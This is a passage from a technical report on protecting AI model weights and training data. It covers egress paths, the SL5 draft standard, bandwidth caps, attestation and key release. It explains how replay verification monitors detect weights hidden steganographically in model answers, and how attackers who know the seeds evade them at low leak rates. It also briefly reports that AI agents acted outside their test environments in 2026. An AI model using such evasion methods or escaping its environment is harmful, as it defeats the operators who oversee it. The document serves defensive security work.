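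The reference data is a problem for air-gapped sites because it must be reachable during attestation, or the operator must cache it beforehand, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. NVIDIA sells an on-premises cache, Trust Outpost, which its *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends for air-gapped systems and sites with strict data sovereignty rules. But a cache can go out of date. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate on Monday and the operator doesn't refresh the cache until Friday, the site accepts the revoked certificate for four days. The configuration template includes a test that expired reference data blocks the release of keys, so if the operator forgets to refresh the cache, workloads will eventually fail to start.

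Google writes its exceptions more narrowly. Its Confidential Space service runs an approved program in a confidential virtual machine, and customers can surround their cloud projects with a perimeter that blocks Google's services from exchanging data with projects outside it. Confidential Space has to download certificates from outside this perimeter to validate its attestation token. The egress rule in Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls* only allows reading stored objects from two Google projects, one with the attestation certificates and the other with the root certificates. Any user inside the perimeter may use the rule, but nobody can upload through it. If the perimeter also restricts Google's virtual machine service, the customer needs a second rule to create machines from the images in a third Google project.

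Unlike Azure's storage tag, Google's rule specifies the operation and the owner of the data, which blocks transfers to a stranger's account. Training makes such a narrow rule harder to write. A program that serves a finished model only has to read the weights, but a training job also writes checkpoints, which are 6 TB each in the running example. Its storage exception must allow these large uploads, so restricting them to the right account matters most for training.

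### Paths that are easy to forget

The rules above cover the network that the workload uses, but servers usually have at least one more. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators remotely restart the machine, change its start-up settings and update its firmware. It works independently of the host's operating system and has its own management network, so a firewall on the host has no effect on it. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses, including leaked credentials, full remote access through insecure interfaces, and attacks that move from the controller into the host.

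NVIDIA requires its cloud partners to put these controllers on a dedicated, restricted network. Administrators may reach it only through a hardened intermediate server, not directly from the internet or the general office network. The provider may separate the network physically or, less securely, with virtual networks on shared switches. NVIDIA's guidance for confidential workloads adds that any program that contacts its maker must use documented application traffic, not hidden hardware or BMC paths.

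Intrusions at this level can be hard to detect. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security firm Eclypsium of how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without being seen by traditional security controls. Eclypsium sells protection for this layer, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The demonstration was about tampering, but the same lack of visibility would also help someone stealing data or weights.

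Data can also leave through backup and logging networks, which connect to nearly everything. A backup server can read files from many machines and often sends copies to another site. A log collector receives records from every zone, and those records may contain the data that the zones are meant to separate. Guo and Tomlinson want data centres to log users' requests and the model's responses so that investigators can detect attempts to copy a model by querying it. NVIDIA wants no payload data in the attestation logs and doesn't let cluster administrators read application logs that contain it. An operator can meet both requirements by keeping request logs inside the protected area and sending only security events to the general collector, but that means staffing and securing a second logging system.

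The network between accelerators, called the fabric, carries far more data than any of these. During training, the chips constantly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's weights. Many clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the operating system, so this traffic bypasses any firewall in the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that training clusters therefore move the security problem from the data center's perimeter (north-south traffic) to the fabric inside it (east-west traffic), and that existing standards have gaps there.

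Operators can divide the network fabric at the switches so that one customer's machines can't address another's. This doesn't help if an intruder is already on a machine in the training job, because the job's machines have to exchange data. NVIDIA requires encryption and mutual authentication for all east-west and north-south traffic, which would stop someone who taps a cable or attaches an unknown device, but not someone who controls an approved machine.

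Data transfer nodes move datasets between outside storage and the cluster, so they must cross the network boundary at high speed. Guo and Tomlinson consider monitoring and logging essential on these nodes, and note that some high-security data centres could limit the transfer rate at their gateways.

AI developers disclosed in 2026 that agents had acted outside their test environments, so operators can no longer assume that only people will look for a network path out that someone forgot to close. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as insiders.

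### The network in the SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues combine several of these measures in version 0.1 of their draft standard, published in March 2026. The draft is a non-binding proposal, though NIST (2026) put it on the agenda of a July workshop on AI data centre security. It describes one isolated network inside another.

The outer one, the SL5 Network, is for developing, training and internally using models. It has no external connections or publicly accessible parts, so a developer would have to serve ordinary customers from elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more to the company in internal use than as a product for sale.

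The SL5 Network can cover several data centres and even a remote office, provided every site meets the same building and staff rules. At each connection between sites, traffic passes through two inline encryptors in series, devices that encrypt everything sent over the link. They must come from different suppliers, so that if an attacker finds a flaw in one, the other's encryption still protects the data. Both need FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3 or above. Thiergart and colleagues think the NSA-certified encryptors available to government contractors may be preferable, if the government cooperates.

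Data from outside enters through a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it for poisoned training examples and other hostile content. Anything they flag stays in quarantine, and people review all of it or a sample. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not enough to stop sophisticated attackers. The air gap therefore does more to stop data from leaving than to stop a carefully poisoned dataset from entering.

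The SL5 Network contains the Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all happen there. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Research experiments designed by a model run outside the Weight Enclaves, in confined environments elsewhere in the SL5 Network.

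Each Weight Enclave must fit in a single facility, and no two enclaves may have a direct network connection to each other. Code enters and the model's answers leave through a controlled boundary, so the enclaves aren't air-gapped in the usual sense, although the draft uses that term. Hardware at the boundary caps the outbound rate so that copying the weights out would take too long to be useful. Any transfer too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, with safeguards in transit.

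The outer air gap blocks uploads to the internet, whether the file is 1 TB of weights or a 20 GB dataset. The cap on data leaving the Weight Enclave does little to protect the smaller dataset, so its owner would have to rely on the air gap and on the rules about which code may run.

The main drawback the draft admits is that its rules hinder training spread across several sites. For the 500-billion-parameter model, a full set of 16-bit gradients takes up 1 TB. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites combine their gradients after every step, they do so 8,640 times a day, which is too often for couriers to carry the data. Thiergart and colleagues say such training may be infeasible under their rules, or may need substantially different methods. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media.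 Reinforcement learning probably suits this better than ordinary training because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which each site can do alone.

The industry is moving the other way. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres with dedicated fibre so that several sites can train one model in near real time. They say companies do this because a single site has limited space, power and cooling. A developer that followed the SL5 draft would largely have to accept those limits for its most valuable models.

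Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether the restriction is necessary. They ask for evidence on whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryptors in series. They also leave open how far a Weight Enclave must be from other systems, and whether a separate rack is enough or the enclave needs its own room or building.

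## How far can limits on outbound traffic prevent theft?

An operator that must leave a connection open can still limit how much data it carries. The 1 TB of weights in the running example is much larger than the text a model produces, so a cap on outbound traffic could let the model's answers through and still make the weights slow to copy. Slow copying gives the operator more time to notice and stop the theft, and if it takes years, the thief ends up with an outdated model.

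### How long a copy takes

The transfer time in seconds is 8 × the file's size in bytes ÷ the rate in bits per second. The fastest rate in the table, 100 Gbit/s, is typical of a single link at the edge of a data centre, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

| Outbound rate | Weights, 1 TB | Weights compressed sixteenfold, 62.5 GB | Dataset, 20 GB | Most valuable part of the dataset, 1 GB |
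|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 5 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours | 67 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5.8 days | 1.9 days | 2.2 hours |

These times hold only if the cap covers the site's total outbound traffic, including its backup and management networks. If 10,000 servers each had their own limit of 1 Mbit/s, together they could send 10 Gbit/s, which is enough to copy the weights out in 13 minutes.

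The value of the delay depends on how well the operator detects intruders. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model this by assuming a fixed probability p of detection each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 5%, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds less than 1% of the time, but one who needs 5.8 days succeeds 74% of the time.

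The shorter time is realistic because weights compress well. Compression normally has to keep a model fast to run, but a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of work to restore. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They call this sixteenfold compression, though the figures give about fourteenfold. After retraining on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used, the model's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test was only 1.6% lower.

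The evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 1.52 bits scored 48.5% on the same test, where guessing scores 25%, but it had only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model. They based this on how closely the restored numbers match the originals and did not test how well the restored model works. Sixteenfold compression is still a sensible planning assumption. For the compressed weights to take 93 days to send, the operator would have to lower the cap from 1 Mbit/s to 62.5 kbit/s.

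They also tried several defences and preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. It needs few resources and is fairly robust, but it helps only after the theft.

A cap protects the dataset much less. At 1 Mbit/s, all 20 GB leaves in under two days, and if the valuable part is 1 GB of expert answers, a thief needs only 2.2 hours. A thief can also compress text without loss. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) reports that a common tool such as GZIP reduces text to about a third of its size, and that methods using a language model reduce it to about a tenth. If the dataset is text, sending all of it would then take 15 hours with GZIP and between four and five hours with a language model. The operator would need a cap of 20 kbit/s, slower than a dial-up modem, to make even the uncompressed dataset take 93 days to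 leave. The data owner in the rented cluster should therefore rely on encryption, narrow allow-lists and keeping most people away from the plaintext.

### Caps in use and in draft

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its model weights. They were among more than 100 security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4, mainly to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls limit the rate of outbound traffic, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying weights. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit, but expected it eventually to be low enough that even a thief who had compromised much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected. To set the limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, which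 Anthropic said also improved their ability to detect intruders.

In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues go further: they want the hardware cap on each Weight Enclave's outbound traffic to hold even if nobody detects the theft. Each developer would choose its own rate, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The draft assumes that the protected models are "substantially larger" than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the developer needs other controls.

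A 1 Mbit/s link is probably enough for a model that serves only a company's own researchers. A typical vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so one token takes at most about 17 bits, and the link can carry 59,000 tokens a second. To reduce traffic further, Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the Weight Enclave, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, and sending out only combined results. They also suggest that a protected model could write high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would carry out.

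The assumption fails for a large public service. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. The tokens alone require 6.8 Gbit/s, and a cap at that rate would let 1 TB leave in 20 minutes. Real services need much more bandwidth because they often send each token separately in about 200 bytes of packaging, which brings the total to 640 Gbit/s.

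Training has a similar problem. A job that saves a 6 TB checkpoint every half hour sends 27 Gbit/s to storage, fast enough to move the finished weights in five minutes. The checkpoint storage therefore has to be inside the boundary where outbound traffic is capped, and a customer renting a cluster needs to ask the provider where that storage is.

Compression can also help the defender. Rinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers more briefly, then compressed the result with a language model, which reduced the text to about 3% of its original size. An operator that compressed answers this way before they crossed the boundary could set a much lower cap on outbound traffic for the same number of answers. This gain is of the same order as the thief's gain from compressing the weights, so the two may roughly cancel out.

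They also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model sends a large one ten yes-or-no questions and receives only ten bits in reply. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that only the large model could solve before. But the small model often did about as well when it answered its own questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 19% with its own answers and 23% with the large model's; on a harder competition, it solved 11% with its own and 7% with the large model's. Much of the improvement therefore came from the extra thinking, and the ten bits can't replace full answers.

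### Checking the answers by replay

Even a low cap has to let the model's answers out. An attacker who takes over the servers that run the model controls those answers and could hide pieces of the weights in innocent-looking text, a technique called steganography. Simple filters for strange text do not reliably stop this, so researchers have proposed recomputing the answers instead.

This works because a model's seemingly random choices can be reproduced. For each position in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving program uses random numbers to choose one. The numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called the seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the server should have chosen.

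Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, build a monitoring system on this:

1. The gateway between the model servers and the customers logs every prompt, answer and seed, with the versions of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample of these records and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
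3. At each position, it compares the token that the customer received with the token it would have chosen itself.
4. The security team investigates significant differences. Alternatively, the gateway can hold back a suspicious answer and have the model generate it again.

A verifier can typically check an answer three to five times as fast as the server can generate it, because the server has to produce tokens one after another, while the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all positions at once. The verifier also doesn't need to check every answer. If a fraction f of all answers has been altered, a random sample of k answers includes at least one altered answer with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. For f = 0.1%, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including one, however many answers the service sends.

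Checking is difficult because honest servers don't reproduce their own results exactly. Computers round the results of additions, so the total changes slightly with the order in which a chip adds the numbers, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt on a large model gave 80 different answers, even though the program always took the most probable token. One changed token alters everything after it, so the verifier judges each token given the text that actually came before it. *DiFR* reports that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when judged this way, and that where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates.

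This sets an upper limit on the leak, whatever technique the attacker uses. If the verifier would accept n tokens at some position, that position can convey at most log₂ n bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. Adding up these limits over all positions gives the limit for the whole answer.

Rinberg and colleagues measured the most information that a model's answers could leak when they are checked. They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, checking cut this maximum to less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could leak, so a theft would take over 200 times as long. In their example, a service that sends 1,000 GB a day could leak a 1 TB model in about a day without the checks and in more than 200 days with them. If the thief first compressed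 the weights sixteenfold, a 200-day theft would take less than two weeks.

The result holds only if the attacker does not control the verification server, alter the logs or predict which answers the server will check, and if information has no other way out, such as through variations in the timing of messages. The method also can't detect a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted copy would do the same.

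### False alarms and slow leaks

False alarms were a weakness of the 2025 design, and a monitor that raises them constantly is useless in practice. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its main text. If these are rates per token and errors are independent, even a rate of 0.01% would mean flagging about one in twenty honest answers of 500 tokens, and a rate of 1% would mean flagging nearly all of them. Rinberg and colleagues left each operator to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens.

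Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 classifier flags as dangerous. In simulated streams of 250 answers from four models, the rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of the streams with no attacker and missed every stream from one of the two kinds of attacker.

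Their replacement keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the score by a factor above 1 if it finds a kind of discrepancy that is unusual in honest traffic, and by a factor below 1 if it doesn't. The alarm goes off if the score reaches 200. On honest traffic the score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 1 in 200 for calibration errors limits the total false-alarm risk to 1%.

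In the tests, no honest stream set off this alarm. The monitor caught every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seeds were harder to catch, and the results varied by model. With one 32-billion-parameter model, the monitor caught all the streams that leaked 0.026 bits per token, but with Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest answers vary more from run to run.

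This is less of a threat to the weights than it sounds, because at 0.03 bits per token a thief would need over 500 billion answers of 500 tokens each to copy 1 TB. The test covered only 250 answers, and a longer stream gives the monitor more evidence, although this helps only if the leak raises the number of discrepancies above the range that calibration allowed for honest traffic. Small secrets are a more immediate problem, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. A 32-byte encryption key would fit into about 17 such answers, and a thief who already had the encrypted weights could then read them. Keys should therefore stay off the servers that produce answers wherever possible, or at least be useless for decrypting stored copies elsewhere.

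The operator also has to calibrate the monitor on trusted traffic with the same model, serving software and mix of prompts. An operator that updates its software every week may have to recalibrate just as often.

### From 200 days to under three

Cankaya and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic estimate from the same 2025 result. Their June 2026 paper describes a device that records a data centre's traffic so that outsiders can check what the centre computes. They estimate that 0.5% of the roughly 17 bits in each token, or about 0.1 bits, could leak despite the checks. In their cluster of 200,000 GPUs, at 2,000 tokens per GPU per second, that is 40 Mbit/s, enough to move 1 TB in under three days.

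The estimates differ because they assume different amounts of traffic. The 2025 example assumes 1 TB of answers a day, while this cluster produces about 73 TB of tokens a day. Replay checking slows a theft by a constant factor, so a larger service leaks proportionally more. Compression would shorten the three days to a few hours.

The 40 Mbit/s figure is a worst case. It assumes that every GPU works at full capacity and that the attacker controls and collects every answer, although most answers go to other customers. An attacker who controls 1% of the cluster's output gets 0.4 Mbit/s and needs 231 days for the uncompressed weights. A real attacker might also not reach the 0.1-bit ceiling.

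Cankaya and colleagues also argue that operators can shrink the leak by removing the numerical noise. Many serving systems already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes results independent of how requests are grouped, reportedly with little loss of speed. If an operator also logged how it grouped requests and divided work between chips, the verifier could demand an exact match, and the 0.1 bits would fall towards zero. Karvonen and colleagues agree that exact checks are possible on fixed hardware, but expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services mix several kinds of GPU and software. A developer could avoid that mix by serving its most valuable model on a single cluster with identical GPUs and software.

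### Distillation needs no weights

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without taking its weights, by training another, usually less capable, model on its answers. This is called distillation. The rival can collect the answers as a customer of the public service. Replay checking doesn't help, because every answer is exactly what the model should have produced. A bandwidth cap doesn't help either, because a billion tokens take up only about 2 GB, which a 1 Mbit/s link can carry in under five hours.

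On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory accusing China-based AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

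A distilled model is a less exact copy than stolen weights, and the rival still has to pay to train it. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through queries alone typically perform much worse than the original. The American government takes the threat more seriously. In April 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Both views can be right, because a model can match another on popular tests and still do worse elsewhere.

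Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, partly because an adversary could use them for distillation. Their isolated network has no public customers, which prevents distillation by outsiders. A developer that sells access has to look for suspicious customers instead, who can be hard to recognise. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary paying customer could easily reach.

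## How does attestation decide who gets the decryption key?

A bandwidth cap can slow the theft of a terabyte of data but can't protect a 32-byte key, so a developer that encrypts its weights has to make sure the key reaches only machines that run approved software. Attestation provides the evidence for deciding which machines get the key. RFC 9334, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, gives the parties standard names. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy and issues an attestation result, which the relying party uses to decide whether to trust the attester.

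In the rented cluster, the attester is the confidential virtual machine that needs the 1 TB of weights, and the relying party is the KMS that can unwrap their data key. The verifier may be a separate service or part of the KMS. The key-release authority sets the policies that the verifier and the KMS apply.

### Measured boot

As a virtual machine starts, the firmware hashes the kernel, and the kernel hashes the program that runs the model. Each hash goes into a protected register that software can't write to directly. Software can only extend it:

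new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings of bytes. If the firmware measures the kernel as m₁ and the kernel measures the program as m₂, a register that starts at zero ends up holding H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂).

Suppose a cloud administrator swaps in a kernel that copies the weights. The firmware adds that kernel's hash to the register before the kernel runs. The kernel can extend the register again but can't undo the earlier step, and finding an input that would return the register to the approved value is computationally infeasible.

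Intel TDX keeps several such values, each 48 bytes long. MRTD is the hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, typically its firmware. Software extends RTMR0 through RTMR3 during boot and afterwards. MRSEAM identifies the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates confidential virtual machines from the host.

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports a test of whether a customer can predict these values on Google Cloud. Engineers at the security firm built their own Ubuntu image and compared the expected measurements with the evidence. RTMR1 matched exactly. They didn't calculate RTMR0, which varies more between boots. They could reproduce MRTD with a Google tool, but Google doesn't publish the firmware's source code, and Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module and check MRSEAM. A customer can therefore confirm that the firmware and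 the TDX module are the expected ones but can't fully inspect them.

RTMR2 stayed at zero because the test image started without a separate bootloader. A register at zero means no software recorded anything in it. If a virtual machine downloads its serving program after boot, the evidence covers that program only if an earlier measured stage hashes it or refuses to run unapproved programs.

### From evidence to key

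Pattern Labs and Anthropic and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describe much the same exchange:

1. The virtual machine requests the data key and receives a nonce, a random number for this request alone.
2. It generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half in its protected memory.
3. It puts the nonce and a hash of the temporary public key into a 64-byte field of the evidence, which TDX labels REPORTDATA. The hardware signs this field together with the registers.
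4. The verifier checks the evidence and sends its result to the KMS.
5. The KMS compares the result with the release policy. If every condition holds, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the temporary public key and returns it.
6. The virtual machine recovers the data key with the private half and decrypts the weights.

The nonce stops an attacker from replaying evidence that an approved virtual machine produced earlier. A cloud administrator could still run an altered program and forward new evidence from an approved machine in its place. The KMS would accept that evidence, but it would use the temporary key to encrypt the data key so that only the approved machine could read it. This encryption also protects the data key from the host, which relays all of these messages.

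On TDX, an Intel program in a separate TEE on the host signs the evidence with an attestation key, because the virtual machine can't sign it itself. A key specific to the processor certifies the attestation key, and a chain of certificates links the processor's key to Intel's root certificate. According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the processor's key and so could re-sign tampered evidence without breaking the chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but customers have to trust Intel not to do it.

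The verifier checks the signature, the certificate chain and the nonce, and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked any of the certificates. It also checks that the firmware has no known flaws and that debug mode is off, since in debug mode the host can read the virtual machine's memory. Finally, it compares the measurements with its reference values.

A customer can check the attestation evidence using Intel's published certificates or send it to Intel's verification service, which returns a signed token. The service is easier to use but adds another party to trust. CENSUS advises customers who use the service to check the token's signature and compare its contents with the original evidence. During its tests, CENSUS found a non-malicious bug that showed how the service could go wrong, and reported it to Intel.

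### Adding the GPU

The weights spend most of their time in GPU memory, so the KMS also needs evidence about the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's GPU protection works only together with a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before passing them to the GPU, and it controls the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who compromises it also defeats the GPU's protection. For this reason, Intel considers attesting both more secure than attesting the GPU alone.

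NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and firmware measurements, then signs its report with that key. On the H100 that Gu and colleagues studied, the report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, using its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one. It then compares the hashes with signed lists of reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version.

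Separate evidence from a CPU and a GPU, even if genuine, doesn't show that the two are working together. A hostile operator could try to pair an approved virtual machine with a report from an approved GPU elsewhere. Intel's service for combined evidence didn't work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its study, so the engineers linked the two themselves. A server program inside the virtual machine created a TLS certificate and put the certificate's hash into the CPU evidence, along with the client's nonce. The client checked this evidence, connected to the server, and confirmed that the server presented the same certificate. It then requested the GPU evidence over that connection.

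The client could now be confident that the GPU evidence had come through the attested program. But the link was made in software, so the client had to trust the program to query the GPU it was using. The server also chose the nonce for the GPU check, so the client relied on the server's code to ensure that the evidence was fresh.

CENSUS found another gap. The GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware but doesn't establish that the driver is intact. The driver runs inside the virtual machine, where it loads the firmware and negotiates the keys for traffic between CPU and GPU, so a malicious driver could tamper with that negotiation. The CPU-side measurements therefore have to cover the driver, for example through a file system that the kernel checks against a measured hash.

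A common format for combined results is still at the draft stage. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose one in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. It covers TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, and the May version was set to expire on 22 November 2026. An optional field records whether all components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". A careful release policy should withhold the key if the field is missing.

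The draft assumes that nobody adds a GPU after launch and that GPUs don't pass confidential data to each other over direct links such as NVLink. This makes it a poor fit for the 1 TB model, which needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

The draft's sample result is also a good reason not to rely on the overall verdict. The verdict is "affirming", but the platform's firmware status is "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories attached. GPU fuses and some GPU firmware also have no matching reference values. The data is illustrative, but a KMS that checked only the verdict would release the key to such a machine.

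### A sample release policy

For the rented cluster, the model owner could tell the KMS to release the data key for the weights only if all of these conditions hold:

| Condition | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| MRTD and RTMR0–3 match the approved image | Measured |
| MRSEAM is on the list of accepted TDX modules | Measured |
| The GPU's firmware and configuration match NVIDIA's reference values | Measured by the GPU |
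| Debug mode is off | A setting that the processor reports |
| The platform's firmware is up to date and all certificates are valid | The verifier's judgement, using the manufacturers' current data |
| The CPU and GPU evidence belong together | The verifier's judgement |
| The nonce is the one issued for this request, less than a minute ago | Supplied by the virtual machine; checked against the issuer's record |
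| The hash of the temporary public key matches the key presented | Claimed by the program in the virtual machine |
| The owner field (MROWNER) contains the model owner's identifier | Claimed by whoever launched the virtual machine |

The signature also covers the claimed fields, but for these it shows only that someone supplied the value. An administrator who launches a malicious virtual machine can type the model owner's identifier into the owner field, so the last condition may help sort requests but provides no security. The temporary key is a more useful claim because, if the measurements match, the approved program supplied it, and the owner can read that program's code to see how it does so.

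Attestation evidence has no field for some important properties, such as whether remote login is disabled. In NVIDIA's configuration template, the virtual machine's image has SSH login disabled and no root shell, and the image's hash must be registered before any production key is released. The verifier checks only the hash, so someone has to inspect the image for remote access before approving it.

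The company with the 20 GB dataset needs its own policy for its key. Because one virtual machine decrypts both the dataset and the weights, both companies have to approve the same image, and they have to do so again after every update. If only one of them approves, the machine receives only one of the two keys and can't train.

Whoever registers the reference values has as much power as whoever writes the policy. In the version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for the Kubernetes cluster manager, the model provider defines the policy, but the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential computing software register the reference values. A model owner that wants protection from the operator should calculate or approve those values itself, because the operator could otherwise add the measurement of a program that copies the weights.

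### Where the KMS runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS:

| Place | Who can get around the release policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's KMS, in the model owner's account | The provider; anyone who takes over a suitable administrator account | Few technical ones |
| A machine that the model owner controls | The model owner's own administrators | Building a secure KMS that checks evidence correctly |
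| Inside the TEE | Someone who breaks the TEE or exploits the approved program | Keeping the key when the machine restarts |

The provider's KMS is the most convenient option and may have built-in support for checking attestation evidence. But an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can get the weights without defeating attestation. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key protects them, edits that key's policy to allow decryption from an ordinary account, and decrypts them. The provider could also bypass the policy, because it controls the machines and software behind the KMS.

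If the owner runs the KMS on their own machine, the provider has no part in deciding who gets the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong, because the owner's administrators can presumably still edit it, and an attacker can take over their accounts too. The owner also has to secure the connection to the cloud and write code that validates attestation evidence. A small mistake in that code could let a malicious image through.

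If the KMS runs inside the TEE, the key never has to leave protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report as effectively requiring this for SL4 and SL5, because the TEE must confidentially generate and store the key that encrypts the weights. At these levels, the TEE must also be protected against physical attack and run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed.

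This is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own. The KMS may have to run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory. If it stops and no other TEE has a copy of the key, nobody can read the weights again.

A virtual security chip can instead seal the key to the virtual machine's measured state, so the machine can restart without contacting a KMS. CENSUS points out that nobody outside can later revoke such a key, even if an attacker compromises the machine. An external KMS can refuse the next request, but machines that need a key can't start while it is offline.

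For every placement, the model owner has to remove old images from the policy. Suppose image 12 has a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside the TEE. The owner fixes it in image 13 and approves the new measurement but leaves the old one on the list. An attacker who controls a host can start image 12 on genuine hardware. All the evidence is correct, so the KMS releases the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to read the weights. Removing the old measurement doesn't affect machines that already hold the key, so the owner has little reason to delay. However, any machine still on image 12 will need the update before it can restart.

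Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a machine needs the key, so that an attacker who steals an administrator's password can't log in to it the rest of the time.

### Approved code can still leak

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* points out that attestation does not stop a function in the code from exporting the weights, so reviewers have to find any leaks before approving the code. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise states that its design does not cover a malicious image from the model provider, vulnerable code inside the virtual machine, an application that logs its users' data, or a compromised key-release administrator.

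Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that loads whatever encrypted model it receives. The program contains no secrets, so the model owner can show it to the cloud provider and to customers. It can also serve many models and may rarely need to change, which reduces the work of reviewing it. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the AI company Cohere plans to publish the full serving software of its Model Vault product so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data.

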